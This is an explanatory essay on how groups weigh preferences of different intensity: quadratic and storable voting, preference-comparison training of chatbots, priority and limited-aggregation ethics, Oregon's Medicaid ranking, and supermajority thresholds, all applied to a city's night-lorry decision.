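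Quadratic voting discourages exaggeration. A resident with 5 points at stake who casts seven votes instead of five spends 24 more credits on two extra votes that are worth only 20 credits to her. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) contrasts this with score voting, in which voters can give extreme scores without giving anything up.

The calculation assumes that every vote has the same chance of changing the result. Under that assumption, squaring is the only price rule that leads people to buy votes in proportion to what they have at stake. Lalley and Weyl's *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) shows that the assumption is false when voters respond to each other's strategies, but also proves that the resulting inefficiency shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows.

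### Linking many decisions

In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) limit how often each person can claim a strong preference. In their example, two people choose between options a and b. Each person prefers one option by either 1 or 2 points, and each person's four possible preferences are equally likely. If they made only one decision, both would always claim a 2-point preference.

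Suppose they now face 100 such decisions. Each person must claim a strong preference for a in 25 of them, a mild preference for a in 25, and likewise for b. The sum rule then settles each decision as if the claims were true, with a coin toss for ties. A person who exaggerates her preference in one decision has to understate it in another. Suppose b is worth 1 point to her in the first decision and 2 in the second. A mild claim gets her b with a probability of 5/8, and a strong claim with a probability of 7/8. If she is honest, she can expect 1 × 5/8 + 2 × 7/8 = 2.375 points. If she swaps the two claims, she can expect 2.125.

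Some false claims remain, because nobody's real preferences will divide exactly into groups of 25. With K decisions, the share of false claims is roughly proportional to 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein also prove that the gains from collusion disappear as K grows. For this they use a version of the scheme that replaces a group's claims with random ones if the claims fit together suspiciously. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later corrected a bound in one of the paper's definitions, but the theorem still holds.

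The proof holds only if the decisions are independent of one another and the designer knows how often each person feels strongly. An AI that allocates donated food every day comes closer to meeting these conditions than a city deciding about one road.

### A test on California propositions

Casella and Sanchez also used their California survey to test simplified versions of storable and quadratic voting. In one sample, people had a regular vote on each of the four measures and one bonus vote. In the other, they chose among four sets of votes: four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or one worth 2. The total weight fell from 4 to 2 as people concentrated their votes.

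Neither system changed the result of any measure. In the first sample, the bonus votes should have made the immigration measure pass, since it had fewer voters but more points for it than against it, yet it failed by 181 votes to 170. In the second sample, it failed by 124.6 to 124.4.

Because a single election provides little evidence, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates at random from each sample and repeated the votes under four assumptions about how people behave. On average, a minority won at least one measure in 35 per cent of simulations with storable votes and 30 per cent with quadratic voting. They scored the results on a scale where 0 matches coin tosses and 100 means that the side with more points wins every measure. Storable votes scored 85, compared with 71 for majority voting in the same simulations. Quadratic voting scored 98, compared with 94 for majority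 voting. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Minority victories also sometimes lowered total welfare. When the simulated voters used their votes as the real respondents had, welfare was lower than under majority voting in 28 per cent of the storable-votes simulations in which a minority won, and in 36 per cent of those under quadratic voting. This may be partly because people concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic sample, 40 per cent chose the single heavy vote, while theory recommended it for only 24 per cent of them.

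### Collusion, unequal stakes and one-off decisions

Groups can exploit quadratic voting by splitting the spending among their members. One person who spends 25 credits on a question gets five votes, but 25 people who spend one credit each get 25 votes. A resident on the road therefore gains more by trading favours with people who don't care about lorries than by buying more votes herself. An organised industry can arrange such trades more easily than tenants who don't know one another.

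Equal budgets, like the 100 points in the California survey, also can't show whether some people care more than others about every question. Suppose the twenty tenants face night lorries, a bus depot, a waste station and a flood channel, and their eighty neighbours slightly favour all four. If everyone spreads 100 credits evenly, each person casts five votes on each question, and the tenants lose every vote by 400 to 100. The budget helps people who feel strongly about one question and weakly about the others, but not a group that stands to lose heavily on every question. Jackson and Sonnenschein's scheme can set different quotas for different people, but the city would have to know in advance who has more at stake.

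A budget of credits has no effect in a one-off decision. If the road is the only question and credits have no other use, everyone spends them all and the eighty win. The lab results and theory are also mostly about questions with two answers, and the city has four options.

For a decision like this, an AI has to rely on ratings and physical indicators. It can at least combine measures with different weaknesses, such as self-ratings and noise readings, and report how large a loss would change the choice. In the freight case, that threshold is 7. If the evidence puts each resident's loss somewhere between 5 and 9, the AI should tell officials that the sum rule doesn't give a firm answer.

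### What comparisons leave out of AI training data

Because chatbot training relies on comparisons between pairs of answers, it usually collects less information about intensity than a city survey would. Developers estimate how much better one answer is than another with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that a person prefers x to y:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

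Here u(x) is how much answer x is worth to the person, called its utility, and β sets how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. Under this formula, a nearly unanimous choice implies a large gap in utility. But Whitfill and Slocum observe that raters will almost always choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The formula therefore treats the two improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always find the best model, no matter how many comparisons it uses.

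Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost when people disagree. They define distortion as the highest average utility that was possible, divided by the average utility that a training method achieves, in the worst case. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. If each person gives one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

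(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. For β = 5 this is about 2.5.

Their proof relies on a minority with a strong preference. For example, suppose that 20 people in 100 get a utility of 1 from answer a and nothing from any other, while the other 80 get nothing from a and 0.1 from each of the other answers. With β = 5, the 20 choose a over another answer about 99 per cent of the time, and the 80 choose the other answer 62 per cent of the time. Answer a therefore wins about half of its comparisons. So does every other answer, because nobody has a preference among them. The win rates don't distinguish a from the other answers, although its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. A method that can't identify a will probably choose another answer and lose three-fifths of the possible average utility, even with unlimited comparisons.

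Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in comparisons, reaches the limit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, has about twice that distortion or more when β is large. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original one, and this constraint can make the standard method's distortion grow exponentially with β. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) adds that when scores must be a linear function of the answers' features, the standard way of fitting them can fail to rank one answer above another even if everyone prefers the first.

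These are worst cases, and distortion may be lower on real data. The definition of distortion also puts everyone's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages it, so it assumes that utility can be compared between people.

A chatbot can avoid some of the conflict by giving different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that one trained model can meet the same limit on distortion within each of several overlapping groups. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, their method had an average distortion of 1.08 in the worst-served group, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. A city can't give different people different answers about whether lorries may use a road at night, because the decision applies to everybody.

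Developers can also collect better data. Whitfill and Slocum trained a model on stated payments, and it predicted new payments with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. Ali and colleagues found that training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22 per cent more than training on yes-or-no ratings, and that keeping every rater's answer reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than using the majority's. An LLM scored the toxicity, and lower toxicity doesn't show that a model treats minorities more fairly. Still, the results suggest that graded ratings and disagreements among raters contain useful information.

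### Averaging people's preferences

Another approach is to build a model of each person's preferences and average the models. Researchers proposed this for the Moral Machine, a project that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Each person's model is a list of weights for features such as the age of the people at risk, and the car would use the average weights.

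Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse this method for a population made up of a majority and a minority, with no disagreement within either group. They represent each set of weights as an arrow and give all arrows the same length, so people who care more don't get more influence. They measure how much the two groups disagree by the angle between their arrows.

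Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share of the disputed cases, and the shortfall grows with the disagreement. Under the formula, a 20 per cent minority wins 15.6 per cent of disputed cases when the arrows are at right angles and 6 per cent when they are 150 degrees apart. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) found that a single model trained on everyone's answers also leaned towards majority opinion in real Moral Machine data.

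Strategic reporting leaves the minority worse off. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that moves the average exactly onto its own true arrow. So whenever the two groups settle on reports that neither wants to change, the majority wins every disputed case. The groups never settle if they are almost exactly opposed, which for a minority of 20 per cent means that the arrows are more than about 165 degrees apart.

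Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to lie in this setting, but the majority then wins every disputed case even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues also consider drawing one person at random and following that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and a minority of 20 per cent wins 20 per cent of disputed cases on average. But each decision depends on luck, and in a single draw about the lorries the twenty residents on the road would face an 80 per cent chance of losing 6 points each.

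## Which objections may be outweighed by numbers

Even with reliable figures for what every resident would gain or lose, the city has to decide whose gains can make up for whose losses. The sum rule counts every point equally, so the full night route wins. Many philosophers think that points should count for more when they go to people who are badly off, or that no number of trivial gains can outweigh a grave loss. Some objections shouldn't be added into a total, so an AI has to sort the objections before it applies any rule.

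### Four kinds of objection

Suppose the city receives four letters about the lorries. A tenant on the road writes that her lease gives her a right to quiet after eleven at night. Her neighbour reports that the lorries will harm his children by waking them. An engineer across town corrects a factual error in the city's noise forecast, which assumed six lorries an hour although the plan allows twelve. The last letter comes from a man who would never hear the lorries but has a wish about how others live, which is that they should carry their own shopping home.

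Officials need to check whether the engineer is right about the plan rather than weigh her letter against other objections. If she is, the forecast is wrong no matter how many people relied on it. Her letter alone could also raise the estimated loss for each person on the road above 7 points, where the sum rule switches to limited hours.

Officials also need to check the tenant's claim, since she may have misread the lease or it may not bind the city. If the right is valid, they have to judge how strong it is. Some rights can be overridden for a large public benefit, often in return for compensation, while others are vetoes that hold however large the total benefit is.

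Most of the remaining objections are reports of harm. An AI should record each harm under the name of the person who would suffer it, no matter how many other people report it.

### Wishes about how other people live

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated personal preferences, which concern what a person gets for herself, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. He argued for leaving external preferences out of the total. Including them can undermine the sum rule's appeal, which is that it seems to treat people as equals by counting each person's interests once. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. Counting their preferences gives the swimmers support beyond their own, which the theatregoers don't get. Dworkin called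 this a form of double counting.

External preferences do more damage when they come from contempt. Suppose each resident on the road lost 8 points under the full route, so that limited hours would win by 100 to 80. If each of the eighty also got half a point of satisfaction from seeing tenants they look down on driven out, the full route would rise to 120 and win, and the tenants would lose sleep because their neighbours dislike them.

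Dworkin accepted that personal and external preferences are often hard to separate. For example, a resident who wants fewer tenants nearby may write that she is worried about parking. Dworkin therefore saw individual rights as a protection against decisions that external preferences have probably swayed. An AI that guessed at motives from the tone of a letter would often be wrong, and its mistakes would insult people. It can instead ask what each writer would lose under each option and count only those losses.

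Leaving out external preferences also removes generous ones, such as a city-dweller's objection to cruelty on farms. But that objection also points to a harm to the animals, which still counts if animals are treated as stakeholders in the decision.

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that when people have wishes about each other's lives, personal freedom can also conflict with unanimous preferences. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

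If each man decides about his own reading, then "nobody reads" beats "Prude reads", because Prude doesn't want to read the book. "Lewd reads" beats "nobody reads", because Lewd does want to. But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so every option loses to another. Sen proved that this can happen under any rule that follows unanimous preferences, gives at least two people a private choice of this sort, and has to work for any set of preferences.

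The circle disappears if the rule counts only what each man wants to read himself. Lewd then reads the book, although both men would have preferred that Prude read it. Sen concluded that a unanimous preference has less authority when it depends on people wanting to run each other's lives. Critics replied that the two could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. Sen doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal without intruding on their private lives even more. An AI mediator faces the same problem if everyone endorses its draft but some do so only because it restricts what a neighbour does at home.

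### Influence in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to her stake in it, meaning how differently the options would affect her interests. Feeling strongly about an issue is not enough, so the man who wants people to carry their shopping would have no say. They accept equal votes in national elections because citizens' stakes there are roughly equal. They also derive personal rights from this principle. Only one person has a stake in what she thinks or where she lives, so nobody else should have power over it.

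If each person's vote has a weight equal to the points they have at stake, the full route beats limited hours by 120 to 100, as under quadratic voting, and beats no change by 240 to 120. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want separate weights for each pair of options because someone may care a lot about the choice between A and B but very little about the choice between B and C.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that knowing people's stakes doesn't remove the need for a vote, because officials often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which side they are on. The city may be sure that the residents on the road have a lot at stake but not know whether they would prefer limited hours or insulation. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give trustees the share of power that belongs to people who can't represent themselves, such as young children. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected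 Principle*, also want votes weighted by stakes but reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of setting the weights.

In the freight case, weighting votes by stakes gives the same result as adding up points. It stops neighbours with nothing at stake from outvoting the twenty, but eighty people who each have a little at stake can still outvote them.

### Harsanyi's case for the sum rule

The economist John Harsanyi defended the sum rule in the 1950s by imagining someone who must choose for a group without knowing which member she will be. If she has an equal chance of being any of the 100 residents, the full route gives her an 80 per cent chance of gaining 3 points and a 20 per cent chance of losing 6, for an expected gain of 1.2 points. Her expected gain is 1 point with limited hours and 0.74 with the small route. These figures are each option's total divided by 100, so a chooser who wants the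 highest expected gain follows the sum rule.

He also proved a theorem that doesn't rely on this thought experiment. It assumes that the members' preferences and the group's ranking all satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. The group must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem is powerful because none of its assumptions involves adding utilities. Getting equal weights also requires treating people alike and comparing their utilities on a common scale. That comparison is the hard part of measuring how strongly people object.

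Critics have attacked both arguments. The philosopher John Rawls thought that someone who might end up as any member of society would not gamble on an average, because her whole life would be at stake. Sen pointed out that the utilities in the theorem represent people's choices between gambles and may not measure how well their lives go. The economist Peter Diamond questioned the axioms for the group. If two patients have equal claims to one dose of medicine, those axioms imply that tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to one of them, though many people think the coin toss is fairer.

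### Priority to the worse off

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "priority view" to the idea that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. In a formula, the value of an option x is

W(x) = f(w₁(x)) + f(w₂(x)) + … + f(wₙ(x))

Here wᵢ(x) is how well off person i would be under option x. The function f, which could be the square root, rises with well-being but more slowly at higher levels, so a one-point gain for someone badly off raises W more than the same gain for someone better off.

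The formula uses levels of well-being, but the freight table gives only changes, so suppose everyone starts at 10. The full route then takes the eighty to 13 and the twenty to 4. With f(w) = √w, it scores 80 × √13 + 20 × √4 = 328.4. Limited hours scores highest, at 331.3, and the small route scores 327.7. A steeper function, such as f(w) = −1/w⁴, gives more priority to the worse off, and the small route then scores highest.

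The result also depends on how well off the twenty already are. If they lived in expensive houses and started at 30 while everyone else started at 10, the full route would win again under the square root. An AI that uses this rule therefore has to know how well people's lives are going overall, not just how the lorries would affect them, and few consultations collect that information.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that a weighted vote can produce the same ranking. Each person's weight in a choice between x and y is the absolute difference between f(wᵢ(x)) and f(wᵢ(y)). If f is the square root and the starting level is 10, a resident on the road has a weight of 1 in the choice between the full route and limited hours, and a resident elsewhere has a weight of about 0.21. If people vote in their own interest, limited hours wins 20 to about 17.2.

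Priority makes a large loss harder to outweigh, but a large enough number of people can still outweigh it. If 94 people lived away from the road instead of 80, the full route would win under the square root too.

### Comparing individual complaints

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that in some cases objections should not be added up at all. In his example, equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on a technician, Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would mean interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match will last another hour, and his injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many people are watching.

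Suppose Jones would lose 1,000 points from another hour of shocks, and each viewer would lose a hundredth of a point from the interruption. Under the sum rule, he has to wait once there are more than 100,000 viewers. Hart, another philosopher, notes that pure aggregation has such consequences even when each small loss is no worse than a fleeting itch.

Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may reject a principle only for reasons of their own, so they can't combine their complaints. In one of Scanlon's examples, Jones is receiving painful electric shocks at a television station, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match for fifteen minutes. Each viewer can complain about the interruption, but no viewer's complaint is as strong as Jones's. When complaints are equally strong, the number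 of people can still be decisive. If a lifeboat can reach either one drowning person or two, Scanlon would send it to the two, because otherwise the second person's presence would make no difference to the decision.

To apply this idea to the city, an AI needs a way to measure complaints. It could measure how much worse an option is for a person than that person's best option. Each resident on the road would do best under the small route, at +0.5, so the full route leaves each of them 6.5 points below their best. The table compares this measure with the other rules.

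| Option | Total | Smallest individual gain | Largest individual complaint | Priority score (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 3 | 316.2 |
| Full night route | 120 | −6 | 6.5 | 328.4 |
| Limited hours | 100 | −1 | 1.5 | 331.3 |
| Small route with insulation | 74 | +0.5 | 2.2 | 327.7 |

Limited hours has the smallest maximum complaint, because everyone falls 1.5 points short of their best option, while under the small route each of the eighty falls 2.2 short. But if the city applies the maximin rule to gains, making the smallest gain as large as possible, it should choose the small route, where even the residents on the road gain. Complaints about missing a benefit count under the complaint measure, but they count under maximin only if the person who misses the benefit also gains the least. Scanlon doesn't prescribe either formula, and someone who thinks losing sleep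 is worse than missing a discount would give the eighty's 2.2-point complaints less weight.

### Small losses that add up

Comparing complaints one at a time can leave everyone worse off when decisions repeat. Suppose each of 100 residents has a project that would give her 2 points and take 0.1 points from each of the other 99. The largest complaint against refusing a project is 2 and the largest against allowing it is 0.1, so the city allows all 100. Each resident gains 2 points from her own project and loses 9.9 from the others, a net loss of 7.9. Under the sum rule, the city would reject every project, because each one takes 9.9 points in total and gives only 2.

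A contractualist can answer that people should judge general principles, not single decisions. Every resident can reject a principle that allows all such projects, because she would lose 7.9 points under it. This answer works if someone can foresee the series of projects and add up each person's losses. An AI that handles one application at a time won't notice the series, so the city needs a running record of how much each group has lost through its decisions. The record would also help the twenty tenants if they lose half a point in each of thirty decisions, since no single loss would look serious.

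### When small claims count together

Some philosophers seek a middle position between adding up all competing claims and adding up none. Frances Kamm argued that a small benefit can be irrelevant to a grave choice. If a doctor can save only one of two people, and saving the second would also cure a bystander's sore throat, the cure should not break the tie. Limited aggregation extends this idea to large numbers. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) named his version "Aggregate Relevant Claims".

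*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) gives a rule for when many weaker claims can outweigh a stronger one. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim, and claims compete if the chooser can't satisfy them all. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The chooser adds up the relevant claims, weighted by strength, and picks the option with the largest total. Under this rule, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death, but no number of mild headaches can.

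Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by asking what a person may do for herself. Suppose she could use her own resources either to prevent her own paraplegia or to save a stranger's life. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but she may save herself. Her claim to avoid paraplegia is therefore relevant to a claim to life. She may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so that claim is irrelevant, and adding other people with headaches doesn't change this.

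Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 64 per cent thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31 per cent thought that neither could, and 4 per cent thought that both could. Most respondents were philosophy students or members of a philosophers' mailing list, so the survey doesn't show what the public thinks.

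In the freight case, the choice depends on how strong a claim has to be to count. The next table shows what each person has at stake between each pair of options. It omits the option of making no change, since everyone prefers the small route to that. For simplicity, it measures claims by gains alone.

| Choice | Each of the 80 | Each of the 20 | Weaker claim as a share of the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
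| Full route or limited hours | 1.5 | 5 | 30% |
| Full route or small route | 2.2 | 6.5 | 34% |
| Limited hours or small route | 0.7 | 1.5 | 47% |

If a claim counts when it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim, all of these claims count and the full route wins, as it does under the sum rule. If the threshold is two-fifths, the claims of the eighty no longer count against those of the residents on the road when the full route is one of the two options being compared. They still count when limited hours is compared with the small route. Limited hours wins that comparison by 56 to 30 and also beats the full route. If the threshold is a half, the claims of the eighty don't count in any of the three comparisons, and the small route wins.

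Voorhoeve gives no percentage. To apply his test, officials would have to ask whether a resident across town could permissibly keep 1.5 points instead of sparing a stranger a loss of 5, and they may well disagree about the answer. His definition also covers only harms with natural causes, like illness, whereas the city would be causing the noise. Many people think that harming someone requires a stronger justification than failing to help, which is a reason to set the threshold higher here than in medicine.

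### Options that nobody chooses

Under limited aggregation, adding an option can change which of the other options is right, even if the added option isn't chosen. In an example that Voorhoeve discusses, a health service can save one person from death, a thousand from paraplegia or a billion from losing a finger. Suppose that losing a finger is serious enough to be weighed against paraplegia but not against death. If the service can't save the dying person, it should save the fingers. If it can, the claims to fingers no longer count, and it should prevent the paraplegia. The dying person dies in both cases, so critics, including Alastair Norcross and Parfit, find it odd that the right choice depends on whether the service could have saved that person.

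Voorhoeve replies that promises work in the same way. Someone with a spare room may decline to take in an asylum seeker because she values her privacy. If she has promised the room to a friend, she may no longer keep it empty for that reason, but she may give it to the asylum seeker instead. The promise rules out keeping the room empty for privacy, even if she breaks the promise to help the asylum seeker. The dying person's claim likewise rules out saving the fingers.

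The analogy makes the pattern less strange for a person deciding for herself, but when a public body decides, whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result. The complaint measure has the same weakness. It picked limited hours when all four options were available. If officials remove the full route, which had lost, limited hours becomes the best remaining option for the eighty. The largest complaint against limited hours is still 1.5, but the largest against the small route falls from 2.2 to 0.7, so the small route wins. The sum rule and the priority formula don't have this problem, because each option's score depends only on that option. An AI that uses either of the other methods should repeat the calculation without each losing option and report whether the winner changes.

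Combining decisions can also reverse results. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least half as strong as the strongest competing claim. In one decision, a thousand people with claims of 5 beat one person with a claim of 10. In another, two people with claims of 8 beat one with a claim of 12. If the city combines the two decisions into one package, with both losing sides against both winning sides, the thousand claims of 5 no longer count, because they are less than half of 12. The former losers now win by 22 to 16. The philosopher Joe Horton used such reversals to argue against limited aggregation. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* accepts that such views can't avoid them but denies that this is a decisive objection. Patrick Tomlin argued that limited aggregation is inconsistent in a related way, and Mann's *The relevance view* defends it against that charge. The dispute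 is still open, but a city that uses the rule should at least not let officials choose how to bundle decisions after seeing the figures.

### Judging prospects or outcomes

So far the city has known who would lose. Suppose instead that the 100 residents live on five similar roads, twenty on each, and the city will draw lots to choose the road for the lorries. Before the draw, each resident has a four-in-five chance of gaining 3 points under the full route and a one-in-five chance of losing 6, which is an expected gain of 1.2 points. What philosophers call the ex ante view judges people's prospects, so on that view nobody has a complaint against the full route compared with no change. The ex post view judges outcomes, and twenty people will still lose 6 points each.

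The sum rule gives the same answer whether it is applied to prospects or to outcomes, but the priority formula doesn't. With the square root and a starting level of 10, the full route scores higher on prospects (334.7 to 331.7), but limited hours scores higher on outcomes (331.3 to 328.4).

Judging only by outcomes would rule out many ordinary activities. Over enough years, a delivery lorry will probably kill someone, and that person's complaint is far stronger than anyone's complaint about more expensive deliveries. Comparing outcomes one person at a time would therefore require banning lorries by day as well.

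Judging a policy only by each person's prospects makes the decision depend on what officials don't know. Suppose exhaust fumes will bring on a fatal asthma attack in one of the 100 residents. While nobody knows who it will be, each resident faces a 1 per cent risk, which everyone might accept if the benefits are large enough. If an AI then identifies the person from health records, he has an overwhelming complaint, although the number of deaths is the same. A city that judges only prospects would therefore have a reason not to find out who he is. A defender of this ex ante view can say that it is worse to sacrifice a known person than to expose everyone to a risk in return for a benefit, but that is hard to accept if the city could easily have identified him. An AI should show officials both the risk that each person faces and the losses that it expects to occur.

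### Oregon's ranking of medical treatments

In 1990 Oregon tried to rank medical treatments by cost and benefit to decide which ones Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people, should cover in the state. It planned to cover treatments from the top of the list down until the money ran out. Perry and Hotze (2011) describe a first list of about 2,000 procedures that was "quickly dumped".

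*A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* (DiPrete and Coffman) explains how the state's Health Services Commission made the list. Doctors estimated what would happen to patients with and without each treatment. In a survey, 1,001 residents rated how badly different symptoms affect health. The commission combined these figures with costs in a formula and ranked the treatments by the result. Cheap, effective treatments for minor conditions, such as crooked teeth from thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately expensive and moderately effective treatments for very serious ones.

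The most famous comparison is between capping teeth and operating for appendicitis, which can be fatal if untreated. Voorhoeve writes that officials ranked tooth capping higher. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, write only that the two appeared in about the same part of the list. They also show how a formula of this kind can produce such a ranking. In their example, one treatment costs $100 and adds a hundredth of a year in full health, and another costs $10,000 and adds a whole year. The state can give the cheap treatment to 100 people for the price of one expensive treatment, with the same total benefit. If the cheap treatment were slightly better, it would rank higher.

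The commission's doctors and other members rejected the list, which never reached the legislature. Voorhoeve takes the public outrage as support for limited aggregation, since a damaged tooth is too minor to count against a death. The philosopher Daniel Hausman disagrees and thinks people felt compassion for patients whom the state might leave to die. He also observes that public health systems everywhere treat minor ailments without much protest. Voorhoeve replies that some minor ailments become dangerous, and that taxpayers may pay more into a system that also treats their own small complaints. In Oregon, however, the people who relied on Medicaid weren't its main funders, so dental work competed directly with saving lives.

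The figures may also have been wrong. Baron and Ubel cite a survey in which people rated life with a small, mostly painless cyst on the hand at 92, where 0 is as bad as death and 100 is perfect health. On that scale, curing 13 cysts does more good than preventing one death. Few people would accept that, and the error may lie in how respondents used the scale rather than in adding up the benefits. Baron and Ubel also had 70 people rate 16 treatments with the costs in view, then showed them a ranking based on their own ratings. Of the 47 who changed the ranking, most tended to move expensive treatments up, as if cost now mattered less to them, though the tendency was weak. The Oregon case therefore shows that people may reject a ranking built from their own answers, but it does not show whether the measurements or the sum rule misled the commission.

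Before an AI system adds up people's ratings, its designer can check them by asking the same people to choose between groups of different sizes. Baron and Ubel describe someone who rates an illness halfway between death and full health but would rather save 25 lives than cure 100 people of it. That choice conflicts with the rating, which makes 100 cures worth 50 lives. Officials should find such conflicts before an algorithm ranks any options.

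Oregon replaced the formula with 17 ranked categories. Treatments that prevent death from an acute illness and lead to full recovery came first, and those that bring little or no improvement came last. Effectiveness and cost affected the order only within a category, so a tooth cap could no longer rank above an appendix operation just because it was cheaper. This resembles limited aggregation, although the commission moved some treatments by hand at the end.

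Then federal lawyers objected that the survey might have brought in prejudice against people with disabilities, and the commission had to remove the survey's results. The lawyers' worry is close to Dworkin's, because people's answers about how bad it is to live with a disability can also reflect how they regard those who have one.

In 1991 Oregon's legislature chose to fund the first 587 of 709 ranked treatments, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. By 2026 the list had 641 lines, and the state funded 470 of them, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Phase-out Plan for the Waiver Authority Related to the Prioritized List* (2026). The federal government requires Oregon to stop using the list to limit coverage in this way by January 1, 2027. The state will then decide coverage by medical necessity, and it expects the extra treatments to raise its payments to health plans by about 0.7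 per cent.

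## Majority thresholds and fixed vetoes

The rules for weighing claims need an estimate of what each person stands to gain or lose. Legislatures and committees usually count votes instead, and they protect minorities by requiring more than a simple majority for a change or by letting certain people veto it. An AI that advises a public body will often have to work within such rules.

### What majority rule leaves out

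Majority rule treats both options alike, which is one of the properties that single it out in May's theorem. A supermajority rule favours one option by requiring the other to win a set share of support above one half. If opening the road takes 75 votes in 100, 26 people can keep it closed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, such a rule can make sense where there is a presumption in favour of one option, such as a defendant's innocence in a jury trial.

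Another argument for majority rule, the Rae–Taylor theorem, is based on how often people get their way. Suppose each person is equally likely to favour either option, and gets 1 point if the decision matches her vote and nothing if it doesn't. Majority rule then gives everyone the highest expected score. In a group of three, a person loses a majority vote only when both others disagree with her, so she gets her way three-quarters of the time. If a change needs all three votes, she always gets her way when she opposes it but only a quarter of the time when she wants it, an average of five-eighths.

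Neither theorem accounts for intensity. In May's theorem, voters can say only which option they prefer, and the Rae–Taylor theorem assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, which isn't true in the freight case.

Suppose a group chooses between two options under a rule that treats everyone alike and gives nobody a reason to lie, whatever the others do. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) proves that the result can then depend only on how many people are on each side, not on how strongly they feel. The designer can still choose how many votes an option needs, and that threshold can stand in for strength of feeling.

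### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a share p of n people supports a change. Each supporter gains g points and each opponent loses l. The total gain is

n × (p × g − (1 − p) × l)

This is positive only when

p > l / (g + l)

The threshold is one half if each opponent loses as much as each supporter gains, and two-thirds if each opponent loses twice as much. The table applies the formula to the freight case.

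| Choice | Gain to each supporter | Loss to each opponent | Share needed | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full route over no change | 3 | 6 | 67% | 80% |
| The same, if each opponent loses 13 | 3 | 13 | 81% | 80% |
| Limited hours over no change | 1.5 | 1 | 40% | 80% |
| Full route over limited hours | 1.5 | 5 | 77% | 80% |

The full route easily clears its threshold when the loss is 6, but narrowly fails when the loss is 13. The totals confirm that failure, since the eighty gain 240 points and the twenty lose 260.

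Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, derive an equivalent formula for unions of countries and apply it to European Union voting thresholds. The Nice Treaty required 73.9 per cent of weighted votes, which would maximise total welfare if opponents of a change typically lost about three times as much as supporters gained. For the 65 per cent threshold in the proposed EU constitution, which never came into force, the ratio is about 1.86. An AI can make the same calculation for any body it advises and tell members what ratio of losses to gains would justify their voting rule.

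In this model, the threshold is separate from the number of votes each country should have. A country's weight depends on how much its population can be expected to gain or lose, given how its representative votes. Suppose two countries have one voter each and a third has three voters who always agree. With a threshold of one half, the large country decides everything. If losses count double, the threshold rises to two-thirds, and the large country needs support from one of the others to pass a change. The formula assumes that preferences in one country are independent of those in another, which is doubtful for neighbours with similar economies.

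A threshold is also a crude substitute for measuring how strong objections are, because it counts votes and so treats a loss of 60 points like a loss of 6. A city can do somewhat better by setting different thresholds for different kinds of decision, such as a high one for plans that disturb people's sleep and a lower one for bus timetables.

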